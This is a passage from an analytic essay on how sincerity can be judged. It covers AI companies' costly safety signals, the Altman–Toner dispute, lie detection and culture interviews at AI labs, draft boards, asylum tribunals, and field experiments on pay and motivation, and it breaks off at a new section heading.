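*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied these ideas to AI. It distinguished four kinds of costly signal by when the sender bears the cost and whether the sender's later behavior changes that cost.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
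| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does in the meantime | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the cost depending on what it does later | Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

CSET defined costly signals as acts or statements for which the sender loses something if it fails to follow through. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, because a company that builds a testing laboratory has spent the money whether or not it later heeds the results. The laboratory is evidence of sincerity only if insincere companies are less willing to build one than sincere companies are.

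Patell and Guest examined the same four mechanisms and were doubtful about sunk and installment costs when the eventual prize is very large. Someone planning to break a promise can bear both kinds of cost and wait for the prize. Tied hands can work if those who made the promise would lose more than they gain by breaking it, but that requires an audience that will notice the breach and still be able to punish it. A company that wrote its own promise may also be able to rewrite it, as Anthropic did in the 2026 change that the AI Now Institute criticized.

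They were more hopeful about reducible costs. A government could put assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them if the government kept its commitment and seize them if it didn't. An AI company could in principle do the same with money that it would lose if it released a model that had failed its safety tests. If releasing the model was worth 50 to the company, a deposit of 5 wouldn't deter a pretender, but a deposit of 60 would. With the larger deposit, though, keeping the promise would no longer be evidence of sincerity, because the company would have a selfish reason to keep it.

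### The delayed release of Claude

Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back until March 2023. The CSET paper treated this delay as an example of installment costs. According to the paper, Anthropic gave up possible future revenue by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, which made its commitment to safety more credible. Orland (2023) reported that the paper contrasted ChatGPT's launch with Anthropic's decision to avoid feeding the hype about AI by not turning its technology into a product.

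Anthropic's delay in releasing a chatbot is some evidence that its commitment to safety was sincere. The company was young and needed money, and being first with a popular chatbot could have brought in a lot of it. A company that wanted only customers and investors would probably have released what it had sooner.

The strength of the evidence depends on what Anthropic thought it was giving up. Anthropic first decided to wait before ChatGPT's success was known, so its leaders may have expected to lose much less than they seem to have lost. They may also have thought that Claude needed more work, or that restraint would help them recruit people who worried about AI risk. The CSET paper concluded that Anthropic's motive was to promote better industry norms and not to win market share later, but the delay alone can't establish that.

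Some critics doubted that the delay slowed the race. A commenter on an online forum suspected that word of Claude had reached OpenAI and helped prompt it to build ChatGPT, though the commenter gave this theory only about a 30% chance. Even if the theory is true and the delay didn't work, Anthropic could still have sincerely meant to slow the race.

Anthropic's later behavior has changed how some people see the delay. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on an effective altruism forum, includes the complaint that Anthropic's leaders gave investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then released models that did. A patient pretender could have acted this way, but so could sincere founders who changed their minds as competition grew, or who never meant to promise as much as their listeners heard. Messages from 2022 in which Anthropic's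 leaders discussed what they expected to lose by waiting would be better evidence than anything the company has published since.

### The dispute between Sam Altman and Helen Toner

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was also on OpenAI's board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* describes the paper as criticizing the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" on safety that it may have started. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met with Toner about the paper and complained of the harm it did in an email obtained by the New York Times. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Futurism reported that he thought the paper put OpenAI at risk during a federal investigation into the company.

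Altman then tried to have Toner removed from the board, according to a Times report summarized in The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. In November 2023, she and three other directors fired him. Many OpenAI employees threatened to leave, he returned within days, and Toner resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that she accused him of repeated dishonesty in a May 2024 interview.

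The email shows that Altman objected to public criticism, which executives do whether or not they care about safety. He might have sincerely cared about safety and still expected a director to raise her criticisms in private, particularly during an investigation. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom the blogger Simon Willison quoted, thought the paper was only a pretext and that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint allies and keep control of the board for good.

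Toner's criticism is easier to interpret. She risked her seat on OpenAI's board by praising a competitor, and she lacked the obvious motive a director has for praising her own company, so she probably meant what she wrote. She could still have been wrong about Anthropic, which she may have known less well than OpenAI.

### When rivals doubt a warning

AI companies also have to judge each other's sincerity. A lab that discovers a dangerous behavior in its models may want its rivals to slow down for everyone's safety. But the lab would also gain if they slowed down when there was no danger, so they have reason to suspect it of exaggerating. Crawford and Sobel described a similar situation, in which conflicting interests make a warning less informative.

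*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two competing labs, each with private evidence about the danger. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other lab its evidence. Fear of losing the race can trap the labs into setting too high a risk threshold for acting, so that even compelling warnings don't produce joint action. A lab that shares only its most alarming findings can make things worse, because its rival learns to distrust whatever it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to check the evidence for itself.

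Another 2026 model examines when firms would stop racing toward a disaster. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in his newsletter, *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), every equilibrium ends in disaster if firms have little trust in each other. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to the end, and either outcome can sustain itself. With high trust, two rational firms become very unlikely to race forever.

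Better information about rivals doesn't always help in this model. If a firm can quickly detect whether its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait for proof before stopping. At moderate levels of trust, a small improvement in transparency can therefore remove the equilibrium in which both stop early. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

That kind of proof is difficult for a company to provide. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, explains some of the reasons in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. The same AI system can have harmless and harmful uses, and the evidence that would reassure outsiders may also reveal trade secrets or private data, or help someone steal the model. He takes some hope from arms control, where rival states agreed on inspections of nuclear weapons sites that let them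 check compliance without revealing everything they wanted to protect.

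## Can interviewers tell who means it?

Employers struggle to tell whether applicants are sincere, much as regulators do with companies. A lab may want staff who would put safety ahead of their own pay, but some applicants have only learned to sound as if they would. Labs mostly try to tell the two groups apart by interviewing them.

### How often people spot a lie

Most people are only slightly better than a coin toss at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged strangers' statements without training or lie detectors. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time; the judges averaged 54%. They recognized 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, partly because they tended to believe what they heard.

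Relative to how much results vary, this ability was larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study, and Bond and DePaulo did not consider it negligible. But an effect can show up reliably across thousands of people and still be of little use for judging one applicant.

Watching someone's face and posture doesn't seem to help interviewers judge sincerity. People who saw only silent video did worse than people who read a transcript. Speakers also looked more deceptive when they had a strong reason to want to be believed, so an applicant who badly wants the job might seem less honest than one who hardly cares. Experience doesn't help much either. Police officers, judges and psychologists are no more accurate than students, and people who are confident in their judgments are no more accurate than those who are hesitant.

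*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) examined whether people miss lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few signs to find. Across 153 samples, people strongly associated seeming incompetent with lying, which could count against honest applicants who interview badly. But the bigger problem was that liars and honest people behave so similarly. Training interviewers to read body language would therefore help an employer less than asking questions that are harder for liars than for honest people.

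The experiments differ from job interviews. Many of the lies were trivial, and the judges usually had only a brief encounter with the speaker, while an interviewer can ask follow-up questions for 45 minutes. Still, people rarely catch lies by observing the speaker in ordinary life either. When Park and colleagues asked students in 2002 how they had discovered a lie, most said they had heard from someone else, found physical evidence or been given a confession, often long afterwards.

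### Job interviews and personality tests

Applicants can mislead an interviewer without lying outright. Psychologists use the term "impression management" for people's efforts, honest or deceptive, to shape how an assessor sees them. An honest applicant may describe well a worry about AI risk that they have had for years, while a deceptive one may invent that worry the night before the interview.

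*Interviewers' perceptions of impression management in employment interviews* (Roulin, Bangerter and Levashina, 2014) compared applicants' own reports of these tactics with what interviewers noticed in real job interviews, and warned that interviewers may wrongly believe they can see through an applicant. *Honest And Deceptive Impression Management In The Employment Interview* (2015), by the same three researchers, reported five experiments in which 246 professional interviewers and 270 novices tried to spot the tactics on video as they happened. Participants often failed, and they were worse at spotting deceptive tactics than honest ones. How well they did depended on the type of question but not on the interviewer's experience.

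The interviewers' ratings were also related to the tactics they thought they had seen, so an interviewer who tries to mark down fakers may mark down the wrong people.

Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) noted that earlier studies gave conflicting answers on whether faking improved an applicant's ratings at all. Faking can raise ratings, but it also tends to make answers less plausible and more hesitant, and a careful interviewer can look for those signs.

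Interviews can still be useful. In a 2022 review of hiring methods, Sackett and colleagues ranked structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, among the best predictors of job performance. But an interviewer can learn whether an applicant reasons well about a failed safety test and still not know if she would hold back the release.

Written tests have a similar weakness. Personality tests ask people to describe themselves, and integrity tests ask about attitudes to theft and rule-breaking or about past misconduct. In 1999 Viswesvaran and Ones combined studies in which researchers told people to make a good impression on a personality test. They raised their scores by roughly half a standard deviation or more, enough to move an average person past about two-thirds of honest test-takers.

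Integrity tests do have some predictive power. Van Iddekinge and colleagues reported in 2012 a correlation of 0.32 between test scores and misconduct at work (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct and 0.15 when the information came from elsewhere, such as company records. People who fake the test may also hide their later misconduct, which would inflate the 0.42 figure. The 0.15 figure may be too low, because employers don't catch most misconduct.

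### Hiring for compassion in the English health service

England has tried hiring for values on a very large scale. Between 2005 and 2009 many patients at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, suffered terrible neglect. Robert Francis led the public inquiry, and one of the 290 recommendations in his 2013 report was that regulators consider testing would-be nurses' attitudes to caring and compassion.

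Health Education England, which then oversaw the training of health workers, responded with a program called values-based recruitment. From 2015 it expected universities to use the approach when choosing students for courses that the National Health Service (NHS) funded. The values came from the NHS Constitution and included compassion, respect and dignity.

Recruiters could use structured interviews or "multiple mini-interviews", in which applicants move between short stations with a different assessor at each, so that no one person's impression decides the outcome. They could also use situational judgment tests, in which an applicant might read about a nurse who is rude to a confused patient, then rank several ways of responding.

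These methods make assessors more consistent, and they are probably fairer than a chat about why someone wants to be a nurse. But most applicants can work out that they should not ignore the rude colleague. It is harder to test whether they would speak up at 4 a.m., when the colleague is senior and the ward is short of staff.

Evaluations of the program mostly covered how recruiters used its methods, what applicants and staff thought of them, and whether scores predicted later results in training. None appears to have shown that the program improved patient care. That would have been hard to show because the program spread across the country without a comparison group, while hospitals were also changing their inspections and staffing in response to the same scandal.

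Recruitment may also not have been the main problem. Francis laid much of the blame on the trust's board, which put finances and targets first and failed to listen to patients and staff. Even kind nurses can give poor care when a hospital assigns each of them too many patients.

### Draft boards and asylum tribunals

Some officials have to judge sincerity, even when it is hard. When the United States drafted men into the army, it excused conscientious objectors, whose beliefs forbade them to take part in any war. Many men who were not pacifists also wanted to avoid service, so local boards of volunteers had to decide who was sincere.

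Philip Witmer, a Jehovah's Witness, first asked his draft board to defer him as a farm worker and promised to produce more for the war effort. He later claimed an exemption as a minister, then as a conscientious objector who could not do even noncombatant work. The board refused, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision in *Witmer v. United States* (1955). The Court said sincerity was "purely a subjective question", so anything that cast doubt on a man's truthfulness was relevant. Witmer's earlier statements counted against him because he had made them while asking for something else.

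Under *United States v. Seeger* (1965), officials could ask whether a conscientious objector sincerely held his belief, but not whether it was true. Daniel Seeger objected to war on ethical grounds and would not say whether he believed in God, although the law exempted only objectors who believed in a "Supreme Being". The Supreme Court decided that a sincere belief could qualify if it held the same place in the objector's life as belief in God holds in a conventional believer's.

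The application form asked men how they had acquired their beliefs and which of their actions showed how deeply they held them. Boards also considered letters from people who knew the applicant. Counselors and handbooks helped objectors prepare. This must have helped some pretenders, but it also helped sincere men who could not explain their beliefs to strangers, so a board could not fairly assume that a polished answer was false.

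A presidential commission reported in 1967 that the roughly 4,000 local draft boards were applying the same rules in very different ways, so a man's chances could depend on where he had registered.

Asylum tribunals face a similar problem when someone says he has converted to a religion that his home country persecutes. An Iranian who becomes a Christian in Britain may be in danger if he goes back, but claiming to have converted could also help an applicant whose case is otherwise weak. Decision-makers look at the applicant's account of how he came to believe, his baptism, how often he attends church and what other members say about him.

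*Fleeing Persecution* (2016), a report by a British parliamentary group on religious freedom, criticized asylum officials for testing converts on Bible trivia. A pretender can quickly memorize the Ten Commandments, or learn the questions from a friend who has already had the interview. A new convert who reads poorly, or who cares more about prayer than about the order of the Gospels, may fail. If pretenders study harder than believers do, a high score could be evidence against the applicant.

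People who have watched a convert for months can judge better. In 2018, in a case about two Iranian converts, Scotland's highest civil court ruled that church members with long experience of newcomers could give expert evidence on whether a conversion was genuine. But churches want converts and are inclined to believe them. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided in 2020 that judges could form their own view of how much the faith mattered to an asylum applicant, even if a church had baptized him.

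The outcome can depend heavily on who hears the case. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of winning with one judge and 88% with another. These figures cover all asylum claims, not only those based on conversion, and cases differ. But a gap that wide is hard to explain unless the judges used very different standards.

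### Culture interviews at AI labs

AI labs say openly that they want people who believe in the mission. OpenAI's *Interview guide* says the company looks for people "passionate about collaboratively building safe AGI for all of humanity". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Any applicant can read the guide and paraphrase that description.

Anthropic gives every applicant a "culture interview". According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. Interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script, and they also ask about a moral quandary the applicant has faced.

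The stock question describes the kind of conflict that separates sincere from performed commitment. But candidates can say they would accept the loss without giving anything up, and that answer is worth a lot of money if it gets them the job. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026.

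The question may also put honest applicants at a disadvantage. Mills quoted an anonymous poster on the workplace site Blind who had admitted to his interviewer that he would not be happy if the stock went to zero. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," he wrote. One anonymous post can't show how Anthropic scores the question, and the poster may have misread the interviewer. But someone can be very unhappy about losing a fortune and still vote to lose it. If interviewers want applicants to be cheerful about the loss, they will favor people who really would be cheerful and people who lie about it, and the liars are probably more common.

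A skilled interviewer could still learn something from follow-up questions. Someone who has thought about the conflict before might say which safety problems would justify closing the company and which wouldn't, and might admit that they find some cases hard. A pretender would have to invent these answers and keep them consistent.

An applicant can also pay for help. Bloomberg reported that applicants were spending an average of $4,600 on private coaching for Anthropic's interviews, and that some had not expected so much introspection. The coaching firm IGotAnOffer sells practice sessions and publishes a guide to the culture interview, with sample questions, tips and a preparation plan. It considers this interview arguably harder than the technical ones. A good coach could teach an applicant to hesitate in the right places and even to voice a measured doubt about the company.

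Anthropic's leaders seem to know that applicants' motives may have changed. A source told Mills that Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Two former employees said the stock question had not always been part of the interview, although the company has had a culture interview since it was founded.

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), a former employee recalls that a recruiter asked him in late 2022 or early 2023 whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. A pledge, at least a binding one, costs more than saying you don't care about money. But applicants may sign because they think the job depends on it, and a generous person may not care about safety.

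### What a good screen can achieve

Even an interview that works well may leave sincere applicants in the minority. Suppose 100 sincere applicants and 200 others apply, as in the earlier example of rising pay and prestige. If 90% of the sincere applicants and 50% of the others pass, 90 sincere applicants and 100 others get through. The sincere share rises from 33% to 47%, and 10 sincere applicants are turned away.

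The table shows how other screens would do on the same pool. The second row uses the accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found for judging single statements. The other pass rates are invented, since no lab has published its own.

| Screen | Sincere applicants who pass | Others who pass | Sincere share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| One guess at whether the applicant is lying | 61% | 53% | 37% |
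| A good interview | 90% | 50% | 47% |
| The same interview after coaching | 90% | 80% | 36% |
| Two good, independent interviews | 81% | 25% | 62% |
| A strict check of past conduct | 60% | 5% | 86% |

Coaching that raised insincere candidates' pass rate from 50% to 80% would remove most of the benefit of interviewing. A second interview helps a lot if it catches pretenders the first one missed, but only a little if the same rehearsed story convinces both interviewers.

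The strict check works best because it passes so few insincere applicants. To get a group that is 90% sincere while passing 90% of the sincere applicants, a lab would have to turn away 95% of the insincere ones. No interview method described here comes close to that.

Who applies matters as much as how interviewers screen them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic who said the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. This could have happened because applicants became less committed while the screening stayed the same, or because of commercial pressure on people who were sincere when they joined.

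### When applicants name safety as their reason

Amodei (2026) thinks applicants' reasons for joining can improve the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, X. Once they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. He described the same habit at a conference in 2024 and said that after five such messages the other company "gets really sick of it".

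In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, calls this "a cool dynamic". But he points out that getting a job at Anthropic requires cultural fit, so applicants have a reason to cite X whether or not it matters to them. Rivals may then get a false impression of how much X matters to recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

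The timing weakens his objection a little, because Amodei makes the request after the applicant has accepted the job, when she no longer needs to pass the interview. But she may have told her interviewers that she cared about X, and would then find it awkward to tell the rival that she came for the stock. She also knows that her new chief executive wants her to send the message.

A rival could check whether X attracts talent by seeing whether it loses fewer recruits after adopting X, or by asking people who turned down both companies and have no reason to please either. If X does attract talent, a rival might adopt it for purely commercial reasons.

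### Screening for agreement

An interview that tests for shared beliefs can select people who conform. Carla Zoe Cremer made this argument about effective altruism in *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists* (2020). She observed that the movement prized "value-alignment", which in practice meant agreeing with its basic goal, its usual methods and priorities, and even its habits. She argued that a group that hires and funds people for their agreement will defer too much to its leaders and have trouble noticing its own mistakes.

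Such a filter is badly suited to AI safety because nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose a lab asks candidates whether its strategy of building powerful AI carefully is the right one. A pretender will say yes, and so will a sincere person who agrees. A sincere person who thinks the strategy is reckless may say no and lose the job, although she might be the most willing to stop a dangerous release. The question then measures agreement with management rather than sincerity, just as a test of Seeger's theology would not show whether he was sincere.

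Anthropic's staff seem to share beliefs as well as a goal. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post profile, which reported that Amodei's essays, memos and twice-monthly talks have established a "constellation of beliefs" at the company. But Bloomberg's television report described the culture interview as a way to find people who think differently, though at a company with "a very defined sense of their own culture". An outsider can't tell from these accounts how much disagreement the interviewers tolerate.

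Some screening for purpose is still reasonable, because a safety team full of people who thought the risk was nonsense would probably do poor work. Interviewers could ask when an applicant last disagreed with an employer over something important and what she did about it, and give no credit for agreeing with the lab. Applicants can rehearse an answer to that too, but interviewers can check it with a former colleague.

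### Evidence from before the interview

Work done before it was rewarded is harder to fake than an answer in an interview. Someone who published research on AI risk in 2015, when the field was small and badly paid, could hardly have done it for a stake in a company that did not exist yet. They may have had other motives, such as curiosity or a wish to impress their friends. But a person with no sincere commitment to safety is far less likely to have done that work then than to claim an interest now.

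An applicant's old statements are useful for the same reason that Witmer's were. An interviewer can compare what she says about safety today with what she wrote when she worked for a company that didn't care about it. A change of view isn't damning, since people learn, but she should be able to say what changed her mind. It also helps to know whether her view changed when the job was advertised.

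If a lab checking references asks a former manager whether an applicant "cares about safety", the manager will probably say yes, because it is kind and easy. It would be better to ask whether the applicant ever delayed a project over a problem nobody else had noticed, and what she lost by doing so. The most useful referees may be junior colleagues the applicant had no reason to impress. Labs could also call people the applicant did not suggest, though they would need her permission if she hasn't told her current employer that she is leaving.

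A record can also mislead. Sam Bankman-Fried donated money early in his career and later defrauded his customers. Records also favor people who had the time and savings to do unpaid work, and a 23-year-old may not have had a chance to build a record. A lab that relied on the strict check in the table would reject 40 of its 100 sincere applicants, many of them perhaps young or new to the field.

A lab could offer those applicants a trial period of several months on real work. Colleagues would see how the applicants reported a disappointing test result and whether they cut corners near a deadline. Someone who badly wanted the permanent job could behave well for that long, so colleagues would learn the most from what an applicant did when they didn't expect anyone to check.

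## Do low pay and personal sacrifice select committed people?

An employer that can't pick out believers in an interview could instead offer terms that only a believer would accept. Charities often pay less than companies, and some people defend this by arguing that it keeps out people who only want the money. Strict religious groups ask for much more than a pay cut. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth.

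Besley and Ghatak argued in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) that organizations with a mission, such as charities and public bureaucracies, run better when their staff share it, because people who want the result for its own sake work hard without large bonuses. Barigozzi and Burani explain that Heyes (2005) and Delfgaauw and Dur (2007) predicted relatively low pay in jobs where this kind of motivation matters.

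A low salary could then separate believers from everyone else, because believers lose less by accepting it. But whether it does depends on what applicants could earn elsewhere. Suppose people apply for a job if its salary plus the value they put on its mission is more than they could earn elsewhere. The table shows how much they must value the mission to apply.

| Pay elsewhere | Job pays 80 | Job pays 100 |
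|---|---|---|
| 70 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 100 | More than 20 | More than 0 |
| 120 | More than 40 | More than 20 |

Someone who could earn only 70 elsewhere will apply at either salary, even if she thinks the mission is nonsense. The low salary keeps out indifferent people with good alternatives, but it also keeps out a talented person who could earn 120 and values the mission at 30, more than many applicants do. Theory alone therefore doesn't determine whether higher pay makes the average recruit more or less committed.

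### Experiments on who applies

In 2010 Zambia's government was recruiting two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues randomly assigned each of 48 districts one of two recruitment posters. One poster appealed to people who wanted to serve their community, and the other promised a career, with possible promotion to jobs such as nurse. Neither mentioned pay. All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion, so later differences in their work should mostly reflect who had applied.

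The career poster attracted applicants with better exam results. They also scored slightly lower on a measure of prosociality, or concern for helping others, based on how closely they identified with their community and whether they expected to stay there. They averaged 2.34, against 2.51 for the other group, but with 1,585 applicants in 48 districts, this gap could easily be chance (p = 0.237). The people hired by the selection panels averaged 2.55 in both groups.

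Over 18 months, the workers recruited with the career poster each made 94 (29%) more household visits than the others. The share of young children who were underweight fell by 25% in the communities they served. Ashraf and colleagues explain the result with the reasoning in the table, that the most able applicants had good alternatives and would not have applied unless they cared about the work, and that the panels mostly chose able people.

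An experiment in Uganda suggested the opposite. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) studied how BRAC, a large development charity, recruited part-time health promoters, who visited households and sold health products. Promoters' earnings varied so much that three leaflets could describe the same job differently. The leaflets listed monthly earnings of up to 200,000 shillings (about $59), up to 30,000, and at least 7,000. Recruiters showed one of the three to each of 4,863 women, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*.

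The highest pay figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. But women who had already volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure. Women hired after seeing it carried out fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers, and were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years.

Deserranno concluded that the pay figure had changed what people thought the job was. In a separate part of the study, 40% of the comparison group thought that the job put earning money ahead of social goals, and the high figure raised this share by 7 percentage points. But the difference in quitting may also have arisen because women who had read about 200,000 shillings earned far less than that, and Ashraf and colleagues describe the finding as a reaction to a bad surprise.

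The cleanest test of salary comes from Mexico. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) examined a government drive to hire community development agents in poor and often violent areas. Some of the 106 recruitment sites advertised 5,000 pesos a month and others 3,750. The 2,254 applicants took an exam that covered intelligence, personality and motivation.

Applicants at the high-wage sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test than those at the low-wage sites, and had earned about 820 pesos more a month in their last jobs. They also scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about their motivation for public service (by 0.092 on an index of standardized scores). But about 51% of them reported doing charity work in the past year, compared with 60.5% at the low-wage sites. The two groups did not clearly differ in volunteering or on tests of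 integrity.

Dal Bó and colleagues concluded that higher pay had not attracted less motivated people to the government jobs. But the group it attracted expressed more public spirit and had done less charity work, which might be less reassuring to anyone worried about performed commitment. They may have done less charity work because more of them already had jobs and so had less free time. The study did not follow the recruits after they started work.

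### Cheating and public service

Low pay may not keep selfish people out of a job that offers them other rewards. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) tested whether dishonest students in India were drawn to government work, though it did not vary pay. In an earlier version (Hanna and Wang, 2014), 669 final-year students rolled a die 42 times and reported the results, earning more money for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but 34% reported totals so high that fewer than 1% of honest people would reach them.

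Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. The researchers gave the same dice task to 165 government nurses whose attendance Hanna and another colleague had checked at random for an earlier study. Nurses with above-median totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent. The nurses' answers to direct questions about their attitudes to bribery predicted neither their absences nor their dice totals, perhaps because they could see which answers looked good.

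*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite pattern in Denmark, using a similar dice game with law, economics and political science students in Copenhagen. Those who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the rest. The dishonest students cared more about pay, and more of them chose hypothetical public jobs when those jobs paid more.

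A dishonest student in India may expect to supplement a government salary with bribes, while one in Denmark expects little beyond the salary. A badly paid job at an AI safety nonprofit is unlikely to bring bribes, but it may bring status, useful contacts and a route into a frontier lab. Someone who wanted those things could accept two years of low pay to get them.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in what they changed and in how much choice employers had. The Zambian posters changed career prospects, the Mexican advertisements changed a fixed salary, and the Ugandan leaflets changed what women believed about an unfamiliar job. Zambian panels interviewed nearly five people for each post and could pass over less committed applicants. In Uganda, BRAC had only two or three applicants per vacancy, so any change in who applied was likely to affect who was hired.

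Motivation is also hard to measure. Higher pay seemed most likely to attract less motivated applicants when researchers asked what applicants had done, such as volunteering in Uganda or charity work in Mexico. When researchers asked about attitudes, higher pay seemed to do no harm or even to attract more motivated applicants. The pattern isn't perfect, since volunteering hardly changed with pay in Mexico, but it is a reason to trust the attitude scores less.

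Later experiments have tested related questions without repeating these designs. Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021), in *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*, advertised teaching jobs in Rwanda with either a fixed wage or performance pay. After hiring, they unexpectedly reassigned the contracts by school to separate the effect of pay on who applied from its effect on how hard teachers worked. Performance pay attracted teachers who gave away less in a test of generosity but taught no worse. By the second year, performance pay had raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations through its effect on effort alone.

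*Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, compared animal health workers in Sierra Leone chosen by villagers with those chosen by local chiefs. It detected no difference in performance between the two groups, but the comparison was weak because only 100 villages had two different candidates to choose between. Community monitoring and performance pay each improved performance by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

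Employers can measure the work in all these jobs more easily than they can measure AI safety work. A health ministry can count household visits, and a worker who makes them to get promoted helps patients just as much as one who makes them out of kindness. But a safety researcher's most important act may be to report a problem that nobody else would have found. An employer can't easily reward that, so it depends more on the researcher's motives.

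### Strict churches and communes

Religious groups have used sacrifice to select members for much longer than employers have. In 1992 the economist Laurence Iannaccone tried to explain why people join churches that forbid them to drink, tell them what to wear or cut them off from outsiders. He argued that a congregation is more rewarding when everyone else sings, volunteers and visits the sick, so people are tempted to free ride by enjoying the company and leaving the work to others. The church can't measure devotion directly, but it can impose rules that half-hearted members would find too burdensome.

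Iannaccone thought strict rules also changed the people who stayed. A member who may not drink or dance has fewer other things to do, so he spends more time at church. His attendance then shows less about how devoted he was when he joined. People with few opportunities outside the church also give up little by joining, like the applicant who could earn only 70 elsewhere. A church that asks too much will lose sincere members as well.

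Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested a version of this theory in 2003 with records of 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They counted up to 22 kinds of costly requirement, including celibacy, fasting, giving up possessions and limits on contact with outsiders. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many as secular ones. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, even after allowing for size, income and founding date, but secular communes with more requirements did not.

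This is a correlation in old and incomplete records. Rules may have held the religious communes together, or stable communes may have been able to enforce more rules. Survival is also weak evidence that a commune was right about anything or that its members were sincere. Some may have stayed because they had handed over all their property and had nowhere else to go.

Sosis has suggested that religious demands work better than secular ones because believers treat them as sacred, while members of a secular group ask whether each rule is worth the trouble. If he is right, a lab can't expect much loyalty from hardship alone. It also shouldn't want its staff to treat its demands as sacred, because people working on AI safety need to ask whether their employer's rules and strategy make sense.

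### Credibility-enhancing displays

Sacrifices can spread a belief as well as reveal one. In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that people learning from others look for "credibility-enhancing displays", acts that would go against a person's interests if he didn't hold the belief he professed. A man who says a mushroom is safe could be lying, but he probably isn't if he eats it. Henrich used a mathematical model to show how practices that require sacrifice could spread together with the beliefs behind them. Learners who see the practice adopt the belief, and are then willing to perform the practice themselves.

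New employees at a lab might learn more from watching a director lose her bonus to finish a safety test than from speeches. If so, her sacrifice would make some of them more committed than they were when they applied, and no hiring test could have predicted that change.

Direct evidence for the theory is weaker. Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester found in 2017 that people who remembered their parents acting on religious beliefs were more likely to believe in God. But believers may remember such acts better, and parents pass on religion in many other ways. A display also shows only that the person believes something, not that the belief is true. The man who eats the mushroom may sincerely think it is safe and still die from it.

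### When safety jobs pay very well

Frontier labs pay well, so they can't use low pay to find committed people. Their high pay also makes the Zambian result less reassuring. In Zambia, the most able applicants had to turn down better options to take the job, so hiring for talent also brought in motivated people. An able researcher who joins a frontier lab may be taking the best-paid job she could get.

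Sacrifice is easier to see among people who work outside AI labs. If two researchers each earn $150,000 at a safety nonprofit, but one turned down $1 million a year from a lab, only she has given up much money. Employers can learn more about sacrifice by asking which offers an applicant refused than by looking at salary. The researcher may still have had other reasons for refusing, such as shorter hours or the freedom to publish.

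A lab would probably be wrong to pay its safety staff less than its other researchers. People who could do either safety work or work on making models more capable would have a reason to choose the latter. Recruits might also conclude, as the women in Uganda seem to have done, that pay shows what an employer thinks a job is for.

### Pledges to give the money away

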